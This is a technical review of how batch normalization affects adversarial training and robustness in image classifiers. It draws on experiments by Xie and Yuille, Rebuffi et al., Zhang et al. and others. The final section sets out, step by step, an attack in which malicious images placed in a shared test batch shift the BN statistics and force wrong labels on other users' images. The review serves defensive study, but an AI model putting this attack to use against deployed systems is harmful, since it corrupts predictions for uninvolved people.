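Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested this on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 on an even mixture of clean and adversarial images. The attacks were untargeted, with an epsilon of 4, and used two PGD steps in training and 40 in testing.

Robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training with ordinary shared BN, but stayed above 34% with dual BN. A third network used one set of statistics but separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, and it matched dual BN on both clean and robust accuracy.

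They then repeated the test with LN and GN. Neither uses batch statistics, so neither should have trouble if mixed statistics were the problem. With a shared scale and shift, both were unstable during training and ended with almost no robustness. With separate scales and shifts, both matched dual BN.

The BN result has a weakness that the LN and GN results don't have. In the network with shared statistics, the adversarial branch always normalized images with the stored running statistics, even in training, and never with the mean and variance of the current batch. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do without a second set of statistics, but it doesn't show that mixing clean and adversarial images within a batch is harmless.

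The GN result also contradicts Xie and Yuille, whose network with ordinary GN kept 39.0% accuracy on the same kind of mixture. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their untargeted attack, which is harder to withstand than a targeted one and can expose failures that a targeted attack misses. The training attack could matter as much. Xie and Yuille trained against 30 steps of PGD, and their shared BN network lost all its robustness when they cut that to five. A two-step attack may have been too weak to train any shared network. The networks with separate parameters still trained successfully with it, so separation at least makes mixed training less dependent on a strong attack.

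The separate parameters can belong to components other than a normalization layer. Rebuffi and colleagues next trained a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and combines information across the vectors. They duplicated one small component at a time and shared everything else. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, again with an epsilon of 4 and 40 steps of PGD.

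| Duplicated component | Extra parameters | Clean branch, clean images | Adversarial branch, clean images | Adversarial branch, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, mixed training | 0 | 82.4 | 82.4 (same network) | 0 |
| Layer that turns patches into vectors | 591,000 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| Vectors that mark each patch's position | 151,000 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| All LN scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
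| Classification token | 768 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 49.9 |
| None, adversarial images only | 0 | – | 76.9 | 56.2 |

The classification token is one extra learned vector that the network processes along with the patches. In this version of ViT, the final classifier averages the patch vectors and ignores the token, so the token can affect the prediction only through its influence on the patch vectors. Yet swapping the token's 768 numbers, in a network with 86 million parameters, moves robust accuracy between zero and 50%. So a second set of parameters can have this effect without correcting a mean or a variance. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theory of why so small a change is enough, which they list as a limitation of their work.

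Purely adversarial training still produced a network that was 6 points more robust. Putting a weight of 0.6 on the adversarial loss narrowed the gap to 4 points and raised the clean branch's accuracy to 83.8%. Under a combination of AutoAttack and a second strong attack, the network trained with this weight kept 49.6% accuracy, while the purely adversarially trained one kept 54.2%.

Averaging small duplicated components also avoids the choice of branch at test time, and it takes less compute than averaging the outputs of the two branches. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two tokens, so they needed only one pass per image. Changing the weights in the average traded clean accuracy smoothly for robustness, though the trade-off was slightly worse than when averaging the outputs. An equal average of the tokens gave 81.5% clean accuracy, compared with 0.14% from averaging all the weights of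 two separately trained networks, one standard and one adversarial.

### Sending adversarial images through clean statistics

In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the TRADES group) isolated the layer's parts more thoroughly. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at epsilons of 8 and 16, and tested it with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack.

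In the first experiment, the network learned only from adversarial images, but BN normalized them with the mean and variance of a clean batch, which passed through the network only to supply those statistics. Robustness was about the same as with ordinary adversarial training, whereas it should have dropped if adversarial images needed their own statistics.

Zhang and colleagues then exchanged the statistics of the two branches in dual BN, so that adversarial images used clean statistics and clean images used adversarial ones. At an epsilon of 16, the branch trained on adversarial images had 22.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.5% for normal dual BN and 0.5% for shared BN. They find this hard to reconcile with the explanation that mixing clean and adversarial statistics destroys robustness, since a network can learn robustness with either set alone.

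Their main experiment separates the statistics and the learned parameters one at a time. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under PGD and under AutoAttack. When a model has two branches, the figures are for the adversarial one.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | 88.1 / 49.8 / 7.0 | 93.7 / 29.9 / 0.5 |
| separate | separate | 82.8 / 51.3 / 46.2 | 61.8 / 31.7 / 23.1 |
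| shared | separate | 81.9 / 51.0 / 44.6 | 60.0 / 30.9 / 23.4 |
| separate | shared | 85.5 / 49.4 / 43.0 | 55.9 / 21.9 / 10.6 |

Separate scales and shifts provide nearly all of dual BN's benefit at both epsilons, and here the statistics did come from a mixture of the two groups. Separate statistics alone recover most of the robustness at an epsilon of 8 but less than half of it at 16. Differences of about a point mean little, since the paper reports dual BN's 23.1% as 22.5% in its other tables.

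The PGD figures barely show any of this. At an epsilon of 8, shared BN is within 2 points of dual BN under PGD but 39 points below it under AutoAttack. The shared network's clean accuracy is also suspicious, because it rose from 88.1% to 93.7% when epsilon doubled, and training against a stronger attack normally lowers it. One would expect this rise from a network that has learned to defeat ten steps of PGD without becoming hard to fool, as Xie and Yuille's shared network apparently did on ImageNet.

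The 7.0% comes from a CIFAR-10 network with an epsilon of 8, although Xie and Yuille had thought that either that epsilon or such a small dataset made shared BN safe. Earlier reports of success in this setting predate AutoAttack, so they may have overestimated robustness.

### How far apart the two groups are

Xie and Yuille's most direct evidence for two domains was a plot of running statistics, which differed markedly between the branches. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. The two branches have different scales and shifts in every BN layer, and these change the activations that reach the next layer. The statistics in later layers would therefore differ even if both branches received the same images.

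For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues sent clean and adversarial images through the same branch, with the same scales and shifts, and recomputed the statistics. The means and variances of the two groups were very close in the 20 channels they plotted, and the measured gap was near zero in every layer. When they kept the images fixed and changed only the scales and shifts, the gap was large.

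They also compared adversarial changes with random noise of the same size, on a network trained only on clean images. At an epsilon of 16, noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to zero. Yet both shifted BN's statistics by about the same amount. The size of a shift is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms accuracy.

These measurements come from CIFAR-10, while Xie and Yuille's plot came from ImageNet, where the gap could be larger. Two distributions can also have similar means and variances and still differ. An attack can push activations in directions that change the prediction while hardly moving any channel's average. But BN uses only the mean and the variance, so the measurements do weaken the claim that BN in particular can't describe both groups well with one set of numbers.

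Swapping the parts of a trained dual BN network supports the same conclusion. At an epsilon of 8, the adversarial branch kept 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing its running statistics with those stored in the clean branch cut this to 9.2%. The stored statistics reflect the clean branch's scales and shifts as well as its clean images, so this drop alone doesn't show that adversarial images need adversarial statistics. When Zhang and colleagues instead recomputed the statistics by passing clean images through the adversarial branch, accuracy was 46.6%. With the clean branch's scales and shifts, accuracy was zero whichever statistics they used.

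By the algebra above, some scale and shift would have compensated for the swap of statistics that cut accuracy to 9.2%. The swap did damage because the scale and shift stayed the same. The statistics therefore have to match the learned parameters at test time, but it hardly matters whether the statistics come from clean or adversarial images.

### One network with two tasks

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training involves two tasks rather than two domains. The same weights must classify clean images accurately and resist attacks, and these goals conflict. Separate parameters help because each goal gets its own part of the network. On this account, BN is just a convenient place to put those parameters.

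If the hypothesis is right, other ways of separating the tasks should also work, and so should anything that reduces the conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested both ideas with a single shared BN in each network. The first network separated the tasks with two final classifiers on top of shared layers. The second had one classifier and reduced the conflict with an extra KL term in its loss, like the one in TRADES. The table gives accuracy at an epsilon of 16.

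| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BN | 93.7 | 29.9 | 0.5 |
| Dual BN, adversarial branch | 61.8 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| Shared BN, two classifiers, adversarial one | 60.7 | 28.8 | 16.5 |
| Shared BN, KL term | 68.9 | 33.6 | 23.6 |

Separating only the last layers gives about three quarters of the robustness of dual BN. With no layers separated, the KL term does better than dual BN on both clean and attacked images. This may be why TRADES works well with shared BN. A similar penalty may explain why Waseda and colleagues' networks with shared BN kept over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8.

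The KL result, however, is a problem for the two-task hypothesis. If the two tasks were too much for one set of parameters, the network with the KL term should have failed. Instead, training reached a compromise that was also available to the plain shared network. The plain network showed no conflict between the tasks by the measures used in training. It classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and did nearly as well as dual BN under ten steps of PGD, but this apparent robustness was not real. The hypothesis explains why separate parameters are useful, but it doesn't explain why training a shared network leads to false robustness instead of a compromise.

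This kind of penalty may not always be enough. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing added only 2 points of robustness to Xie and Yuille's network with shared BN. The two experiments differ in dataset, network and form of penalty, and neither paper shows which difference accounts for the gap between 2 points and 23.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other normalization layers. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 16. For BN, the last column is ordinary dual BN, so its statistics are separate too. (The paper's labels for the two ViT branches appear to be swapped, and the table uses the robust one.)

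| Network | Shared scale and shift | Separate, adversarial branch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, BN | 93.7 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 22.5 |
| ResNet18, LN | 75.1 / 11.8 | 62.6 / 16.9 |
| ResNet18, GN | 81.9 / 14.5 | 70.3 / 18.3 |
| ResNet18, IN | 92.6 / 1.2 | 52.3 / 16.1 |
| ViT, LN | 92.2 / 1.8 | 58.0 / 12.4 |

Separation raises robust accuracy in every row, as it did for Rebuffi and colleagues. But here LN and GN don't collapse when everything is shared, at least in a ResNet. The networks that do collapse (BN, IN and ViT) are the ones with more than 92% clean accuracy. There are only five networks, but the pattern suggests that collapse depends less on batch statistics, which IN and ViT don't use, than on whether the network can fit clean images almost perfectly while still resisting the training attack.

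### Splitting BN by type of augmentation

Separate parameters might help a network handle other pairs of input types besides clean and adversarial images. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) provides an example with two types of augmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image to make the data more varied. The paper's method, DAJAT, uses both simple alterations, such as shifting or mirroring the image, and complex ones from AutoAugment, a set of learned recipes that change colour, contrast, sharpness and shape.

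Before DAJAT, complex augmentation had usually failed to help adversarial training. In the DAJAT paper's test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replacing simple augmentation with AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 48.1%. DAJAT trains on both kinds of augmentation and gives each its own BN layers, with separate statistics and learned parameters. Clean and adversarial versions of an image with the same augmentation use the same BN layers. At test time, the network uses the BN layers trained on simple augmentation.

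The loss adds a Jensen-Shannon (JS) term to the TRADES loss, which penalizes the network for giving different predictions for different augmentations of one image. The ablation used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8, with one simple and three complex versions of each image. The attack was GAMA, which the same group had developed. Its results were within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's on the main ResNet-18 networks for this dataset.

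| BN layers | JS term | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by augmentation | yes | 86.7 | 51.8 |
| Split by augmentation | no | 85.3 | 51.7 |
| Shared | yes | 86.7 | 43.6 |
| Shared | no | 75.6 | 4.2 |

With the JS term, splitting BN adds 8 points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. Without the term, splitting raises robust accuracy from 4% to 52%. The JS term alone provides most of the benefit of the split, much as the KL term did for Zhang and colleagues. A shared network again fails when nothing ties its predictions for the two groups together, although this time both groups contain clean and adversarial images.

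Addepalli and colleagues also tried splitting only the statistics or only the learned parameters between the two branches. Either split was enough to make the method work, but splitting both worked best. In the trained network, the two branches had similar means and variances in most layers, but their scales and shifts differed considerably, especially in the early layers. The researchers add that even very small differences in the running statistics could bring a noticeable gain.

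### What survives of the mixture explanation

Xie and Yuille's practical finding holds up. Networks that share everything between clean and adversarial images, and train on a plain sum of the two losses, can lose nearly all their robustness, and dual BN prevents this. Their explanation is much less well supported. It implies that separate statistics should matter most at a large epsilon, where clean and adversarial images differ most, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. It also doesn't explain why networks with LN or IN lose their robustness too, since in those networks no image contributes to another's statistics.

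Mixed statistics may still matter at an epsilon of 8, where separate statistics with a shared scale and shift raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.0% to 43.0%. Robust accuracy was 43.0% whether the network used the adversarial or the clean statistics at test time, and the clean ones gave higher clean accuracy, 89.2% against 85.5%. The benefit must therefore have come from keeping clean and adversarial examples out of each other's batch statistics during training. Mixed statistics seem to be one cause of failure in a shared network, at least on CIFAR-10, and separate scales and shifts protect against it just as well as separate statistics do.

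The network with separate statistics and a shared scale and shift also nearly removes the need to choose between branches. With clean statistics alone, it was about 3 points less robust than the adversarial branch of dual BN but 6 points more accurate on clean images.

### Training only the BN layers

In dual BN, both losses shape the filters, so a branch can only use filters already trained on adversarial images. Freezing the filters and training only BN shows how much the layer can do on its own. By the algebra above, this means choosing one gain and one offset for every channel. BN can then amplify a channel, weaken it or reverse its sign. If a ReLU follows, a sufficiently negative offset can also switch the channel off, but BN can't create a feature that the filters don't compute.

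Xie and Yuille took a ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial ImageNet images and retrained its BN layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, compared with 78.9% for standard training. This recovered about two thirds of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, without changing the filters. When they instead took a network trained on clean images and retrained its BN layers on adversarial ones, its accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD was 0%.

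Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, got a different answer in the second direction. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8, where BN's scales and shifts make up 0.15% of the parameters. Starting from a network trained on clean images, they retrained different parts against ten-step PGD. They also started from random, untrained filters. The table gives accuracies converted from the paper's error rates. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

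| Filters | Parts trained or updated on adversarial images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | none | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Trained on clean images | BN statistics | 93.7 | 0.4 |
| Trained on clean images | BN scale and shift | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Trained on clean images | BN statistics, scale and shift | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| Trained on clean images | the same, plus first and last layers | 73.1 | 31.8 |
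| Random | BN statistics, scale and shift | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Random | the same, plus first and last layers | 64.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained on adversarial images | whole network | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Updating the statistics alone does not improve robustness, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' swaps. Retraining the whole BN layer recovers about 70% of the robustness of full adversarial training. With random filters, the network reaches 57% clean accuracy but has almost no robustness, so standard training must produce some features that BN can use against an attack. Benz and colleagues hold that networks with BN rely heavily on non-robust features. These results suggest that the networks also contain robust features, or that a suitable selection of non-robust ones can give moderate robustness.

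At test time, the network with 29.5% robust accuracy could be rewritten exactly with the original statistics and a different scale and shift. The network with frozen statistics could therefore have learned the same function, but training ended at 14.7% robust accuracy and only 22.9% clean accuracy. A likely reason is that changing the scale and shift in one layer alters the activations in all later layers. Updating the statistics brings those activations back into a normal range, but when the statistics are frozen, the errors build up.

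Walter and colleagues believe that the retrained layers achieve robustness by switching off fragile features. As evidence, they show that the channels' gains fell by 0.18 on average compared with the original network. This evidence is indirect, because the average can also fall when gains turn negative, which reverses a channel without switching it off. Counting the channels that stay at zero after the ReLU would be a better test.

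### Reconciling 0% with 30%

The two experiments on filters from clean training differ in almost every respect.

| | Xie and Yuille | Walter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Network | ResNet-152 | ResNet-20 |
| Epsilon | 16 | 8 |
| Attack | targeted PGD, 2,000 steps | AutoAttack |
| Robust accuracy, BN retrained | 0% | 29.5% |
| Robust accuracy, full adversarial training | 39.2% | 41.6% |

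The choice of attack can't explain the 0%. Xie and Yuille's attack was in one respect the easier one to withstand, because it was targeted, but their network still failed on every image.

The number of classes explains a little. A network that gives the same answer for every image can't be fooled, and it would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. A constant answer would therefore achieve part of Walter and colleagues' figure. The 14.7% from retraining only the scale and shift is hardly better than a constant answer, though the 29.5% is well above it.

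That leaves epsilon, the dataset and the network. An attack at an epsilon of 16 can overturn features that would survive at 8, and telling a thousand classes apart probably depends more on fine detail that an attack can easily change. Either could leave BN with too few usable features to select. No experiment varies these three factors one at a time, and an easy start would be to run Walter and colleagues' procedure on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 16. Even the favourable setting falls 12 points short of full adversarial training, so the results of both papers suggest that strong robustness requires filters trained on adversarial images.

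### Adversarial training of selected layers

Zeise and Vlaar revisited the question in a 2025 paper for the NeurIPS optimization workshop. They use partial adversarial training and pre-training, in which only some layers learn from adversarial images, and vary how the BN layers learn. They also study how these choices interact with the rest of the model's design. They conclude that BN layers have an outsized effect on adversarial robustness, given that they typically account for less than 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters.

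Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) had already used partial adversarial training to estimate how much each layer contributes to robustness. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, they found that every layer contributes but the early ones matter more. Zeise and Vlaar also build on work that attributes robust overfitting mainly to the later layers. Robust overfitting is a decline in robustness on new images as adversarial training continues. If layers differ this much, a BN layer's position may matter as well as how it learns. Walter and colleagues retrained all their BN layers together, so their 29.5% result doesn't show which ones the robustness came from.

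## Which statistics the layer uses in training, attack and test

Adversarial training sends images through a BN layer to compute the attack and to update the weights, and the trained network later sends new images through it to classify them. Each time, the layer can normalize with the mean and variance of the current batch or with the running statistics. In adversarial training, changing only this choice changes robust accuracy by a few percentage points. The reported changes are much larger in networks trained on clean images, but the evidence for them is weaker.

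### Running statistics in the last epochs

After standard training, switching from batch to running statistics at test time makes little difference, because the two nearly agree. Xie and Yuille checked whether they also agree after purely adversarial training of their ResNet-152 on ImageNet. In 20 randomly chosen channels, the means of two random batches almost matched the running means, but in some of these channels the batch variance differed from the running variance.

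This kind of mismatch changes the scale of the layer's output. If a channel's batches have a variance of 4 but the stored variance is 3, deviations from the mean are √(4/3) ≈ 1.15 times as large at test time as in training. The later layers were trained on the smaller values.

To remove the mismatch, Xie and Yuille used running statistics for the last 10 of the 110 training epochs. Accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.1%. They tested the change with three training methods, two of which used dual BN, and four strengths of training attack. Robust accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.3 to 3.3 points, which is too consistent to be chance. With purely adversarial training at full strength, the gain was 3.0 points under 2,000 attack steps, 2.2 under 100 and zero under 10.

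However, the mismatch may not be the cause, because switching to running statistics also removes the noise from batching each image with different images and stops gradients from flowing through the batch mean and variance. Xie and Yuille don't report a more direct test, which would keep training the same and afterwards recompute the stored variances from many adversarial batches. If that raised robust accuracy by the same 3 points, the stored variances would be the cause.

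### Attacks in training mode and in test mode

PGD needs a gradient at every step, so the network must process the images once per step before its weights are updated. These passes can use BN in training mode, with batch statistics, or in test mode, with running statistics.

The two modes can produce different adversarial examples from the same image. In training mode, a change to one image shifts the mean and variance for the whole batch, so the gradient for that image includes its effect on the loss of the others. In test mode, the attack treats each image separately. It also targets the network as a later attacker will face it.

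In training mode, every pass also updates the running statistics. With ten-step PGD, each batch goes through the network 11 times, ten times for the attack and once for learning, so ten of the 11 updates come from images whose attack is unfinished. Suppose a channel's mean rises in equal steps from 0 on the starting images to 1 on the finished ones. If all 11 passes count equally, the stored mean is 0.5, although the network learns from images with a mean of 1. If the attack runs in test mode, only the learning pass updates the running statistics, so they come from the finished images alone.

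Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the two modes in purely adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8. Each cell gives two accuracies, first with the layer in training mode during the training attack, then with it in test mode.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 / 83.48 | 48.51 / 48.75 |
| SENet-18 | 82.20 / 84.11 | 48.72 / 48.95 |
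| DenseNet-121 | 85.38 / 86.33 | 51.58 / 51.24 |
| GoogleNet | 83.97 / 85.26 | 48.73 / 48.83 |
| DPN26 | 83.67 / 84.56 | 48.50 / 48.30 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 / 87.38 | 52.19 / 51.93 |

Test mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points in all six networks and changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.34 points, so Pang and colleagues recommend it. But when they trained the WideResNet with slightly softened labels and a smoother activation function, test mode left clean accuracy about the same and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 52.2%.

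They also tried both modes with TRADES. Test mode made no difference to robustness at an epsilon of 8 levels, but added 1.1 points at 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 7.9 levels. The two limits are almost identical, so a difference of about a point could easily be chance.

Pang and colleagues attribute the effect of the mode mainly to the running statistics and much less to the adversarial examples, but their experiment changes both at once. Running the attack in training mode without updating the running statistics would separate the two effects. The unfinished attacks might also explain the mismatch that Xie and Yuille found. However, these attacks should distort the means as well as the variances, and the means agreed in their network.

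Published methods run their attacks with BN in different modes. According to Pang and colleagues, the original TRADES code uses test mode, while Mądry and colleagues used training mode. Comparing the two methods therefore also compares two BN modes. Other settings can distort comparisons far more. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%.

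### Do attacks make the running statistics wrong?

Awais and colleagues make the stronger claim that BN makes networks trained only on clean images vulnerable because its running statistics don't fit attacked images. To test this, they normalized each test batch of 128 attacked images with its own statistics in trained networks, without retraining them. Each cell gives accuracy with running statistics, then with batch statistics.

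| Data | Epsilon, 0 to 255 scale | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 99.2 / 99.1 | 7.7 / 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 93.7 / 93.6 | 1.5 / 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 92.1 / 87.2 | 23.1 / 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.1 | 68.9 / 58.7 | 7.3 / 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 62.7 / 63.5 | 4.4 / 19.0 |

Awais and colleagues report that switching a network from its usual test statistics to batch statistics raises its accuracy under attack on MNIST from 7.7% to 69.3%, without changing any weights. The gain is hard to interpret because they don't state which statistics the network used while they generated the attacks. If they attacked the network in its usual test mode and then switched the statistics, they tested the examples on a different network from the one they attacked. They also report no attack designed for batch statistics.

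An attack can appear to fail when the network uses batch statistics instead of running statistics. Suppose four images have activations of 2, 2, 4 and 4 in one channel, the running mean is 3 and the running standard deviation is 1, and the network misclassifies an image whenever the channel's output exceeds 1.5. The outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so all four predictions are correct. An attack then raises every activation by 3. With running statistics, the outputs become 2, 2, 4 and 4, and all four predictions are wrong. With batch statistics, the mean also rises by 3, so the outputs are still −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the attack appears to have failed.

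An attacker who expected batch statistics would raise only the last activation, from 4 to 7. The batch mean is then 3.75, the standard deviation is 2.05 and the output for that image is 1.59, which is enough to fool the network. Batch statistics make the attack harder here, since it fools one image instead of four, but they don't prevent it.

Some of the gain from correcting the statistics may come from a poorly aimed attack. If wrong statistics were BN's only problem, correcting them should make a network with BN about as robust as one without it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, however, the corrected network kept 46.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 29.0% for a network without normalization and 39.0% for one with Fixup initialization. Awais and colleagues also found that LN, which uses no running statistics, kept 30.1%, compared with 23.8% for BN. They count this in favour of their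 hypothesis, but the same result would follow from any theory that blames BN.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found instead that adversarial robustness fell when they recomputed the statistics from adversarial examples. They give no figures and don't describe the attack, so their result can't settle the question. The results could differ because the attacks targeted different networks.

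Even if the gains were real, they would depend on an unusual attacker who alters every image in the batch. If only one image in 128 is adversarial, the batch mean moves by less than 1% of the shift in that image's activations, so the batch statistics barely adjust to it.

### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are also impractical when images arrive a few at a time. Awais and colleagues found that accuracy with BN collapsed when they computed the statistics from small test batches. They proposed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range in place of the standard deviation:

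$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{r^{\,p}},\qquad r=\max_i x_i-\min_i x_i .$$

The formula uses $p = 0.2$ and leaves out the learned scale and shift. For activations of 1, 3, 3 and 9, the mean is 4 and the range is 8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by $8^{0.2}$, which is about 1.52, gives −1.98, −0.66, −0.66 and 3.30. BN would give −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67.

Awais and colleagues chose the range because it controls large activations without an estimate of the variance, and because earlier work had linked outliers in the activations to adversarial vulnerability. With a power as low as 0.2, RobustNorm also does much less than BN to amplify the directions in which the training data barely vary, which BN's gain can turn into a weakness. If one channel varies a hundred times less than another, BN multiplies it by a factor a hundred times as large, while RobustNorm's factor is only $100^{0.2}$, or about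 2.5, times as large. The weaker amplification would be a real source of robustness, unrelated to any shift in the running statistics.

The table gives accuracy under PGD. The last column uses a running mean but still takes the range from the test batch.

| Network and data | BN, running statistics | BN, batch statistics | RobustNorm | RobustNorm, running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38, CIFAR-10 | 25.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
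| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 29.1 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 4.4 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 18.7 |

RobustNorm's new formula adds little over BN with batch statistics on ImageNet, but it adds 5 to 22 points on CIFAR-10. The smaller gains are uncertain because Awais and colleagues report the BN baseline twice, with values up to 5 points apart. Using the running mean lets RobustNorm handle small test batches with little loss of robustness.

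The doubt about the attack also applies to RobustNorm, which takes statistics from the test batch too. Accuracy above 70% under PGD would be remarkable for a network that has never seen an adversarial example. Confirming it would take both AutoAttack and an attack that follows the gradient through the batch's mean and range, and Awais and colleagues used neither. In the abstract of the journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae (2023) describe RobustNorm more modestly as "first steps towards a solution".

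### Re-estimating the statistics for corrupted images

Changing the statistics at test time helps more clearly when images are altered by accident rather than by an attacker. Fog or a dirty lens, for example, alters every image from a camera in a similar way. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the running statistics with statistics from the corrupted images, without labels or retraining. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%.

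With few images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the old ones. If $\mu_s$ is the running mean, $\mu_t$ the mean of $n$ test images, and $N$ a chosen constant, the layer uses

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t ,$$

and it blends the variances in the same way. $N$ is the number of test images that the running statistics are worth. With $N=16$, a stored mean of 4 and a mean of 7 over eight test images, the blended mean is 5.

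Without the blend, adaptation needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With the blend, eight images gave 48.6% accuracy, and even a single image helped. Benz and colleagues, working independently on the same idea, also found little benefit beyond 32 images. All these tests used batches with one type of corruption at one severity. A camera whose images vary more would need a larger batch, or might not benefit at all.

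This reverses BN's usual disadvantage. The table gives error on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so lower is better.

| Normalization | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Fixup) | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| GN | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| BN, running statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| BN, re-estimated statistics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

At every depth, BN has the highest error with running statistics and the lowest with re-estimated ones. GN and networks without normalization have no stored statistics to re-estimate. But re-estimation didn't help large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it slightly raised the error in one of them.

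The effect of re-estimating the batch normalization statistics depends on the type of corruption. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C at medium severity. Re-estimation raised accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3% under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 90.4% to 82.6% on brightened images, where the original statistics already worked well. Most of the benefit came from the early layers. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics in only the first third of the network raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, while doing so in only the last third raised it to 74.5%.

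Re-estimating the statistics also helps adversarially trained networks. With running statistics, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at an epsilon of 8 had 23.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the standard network. Re-estimation raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain for a network trained at the same epsilon was smaller, from 79.2% to 82.3%. These figures measure resistance to corruption and don't show whether re-estimation preserves the resistance to attacks that adversarial training provides. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) applies re-estimation to provable robustness, with a certification method that doesn't require a large set of test images from one distribution.

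### Attacks through a shared batch

Running statistics keep test images independent of each other. Re-estimating the statistics from the test batch removes this independence, so an attacker who contributes images to a batch can change the predictions for other people's images. Images in a training batch affect each other through the same mechanism.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this into an attack. The attacker picks a victim image in the batch and a wrong label for it, and then repeats four steps:

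1. put the malicious images in the batch with everyone else's;
2. recompute the mean and variance in every BN layer;
3. measure how far the network is from giving the victim image the wrong label;
4. adjust the pixels of the malicious images, as in PGD, to bring it closer.

The attacker never changes the victim image. In the main experiments, the malicious images could have any valid pixel values, since an attacker has no need to disguise an image that isn't the target. The table gives the share of attempts in which the victim received the chosen label when the network re-estimated only its BN statistics, using batches of 200 images.

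| Data | 5 malicious | 10 malicious | 20 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 25.9 | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 46.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.8 | 99.5 | 100 | – |

One malicious image can alter the outputs for every other image in the batch, but reliably forcing a particular label required 5% to 20% of the batch to be malicious. Some adaptation methods also update BN's scale and shift on the test images, but this offered little protection. With ten malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six methods studied.

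An attacker can also target all the other images in a batch at once. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error on the others from 47.8% to 79.0%. The attacker can also disguise the malicious images, but then needs more of them. With changes limited to an epsilon of 8, which are almost invisible, 32 malicious images gave a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C.

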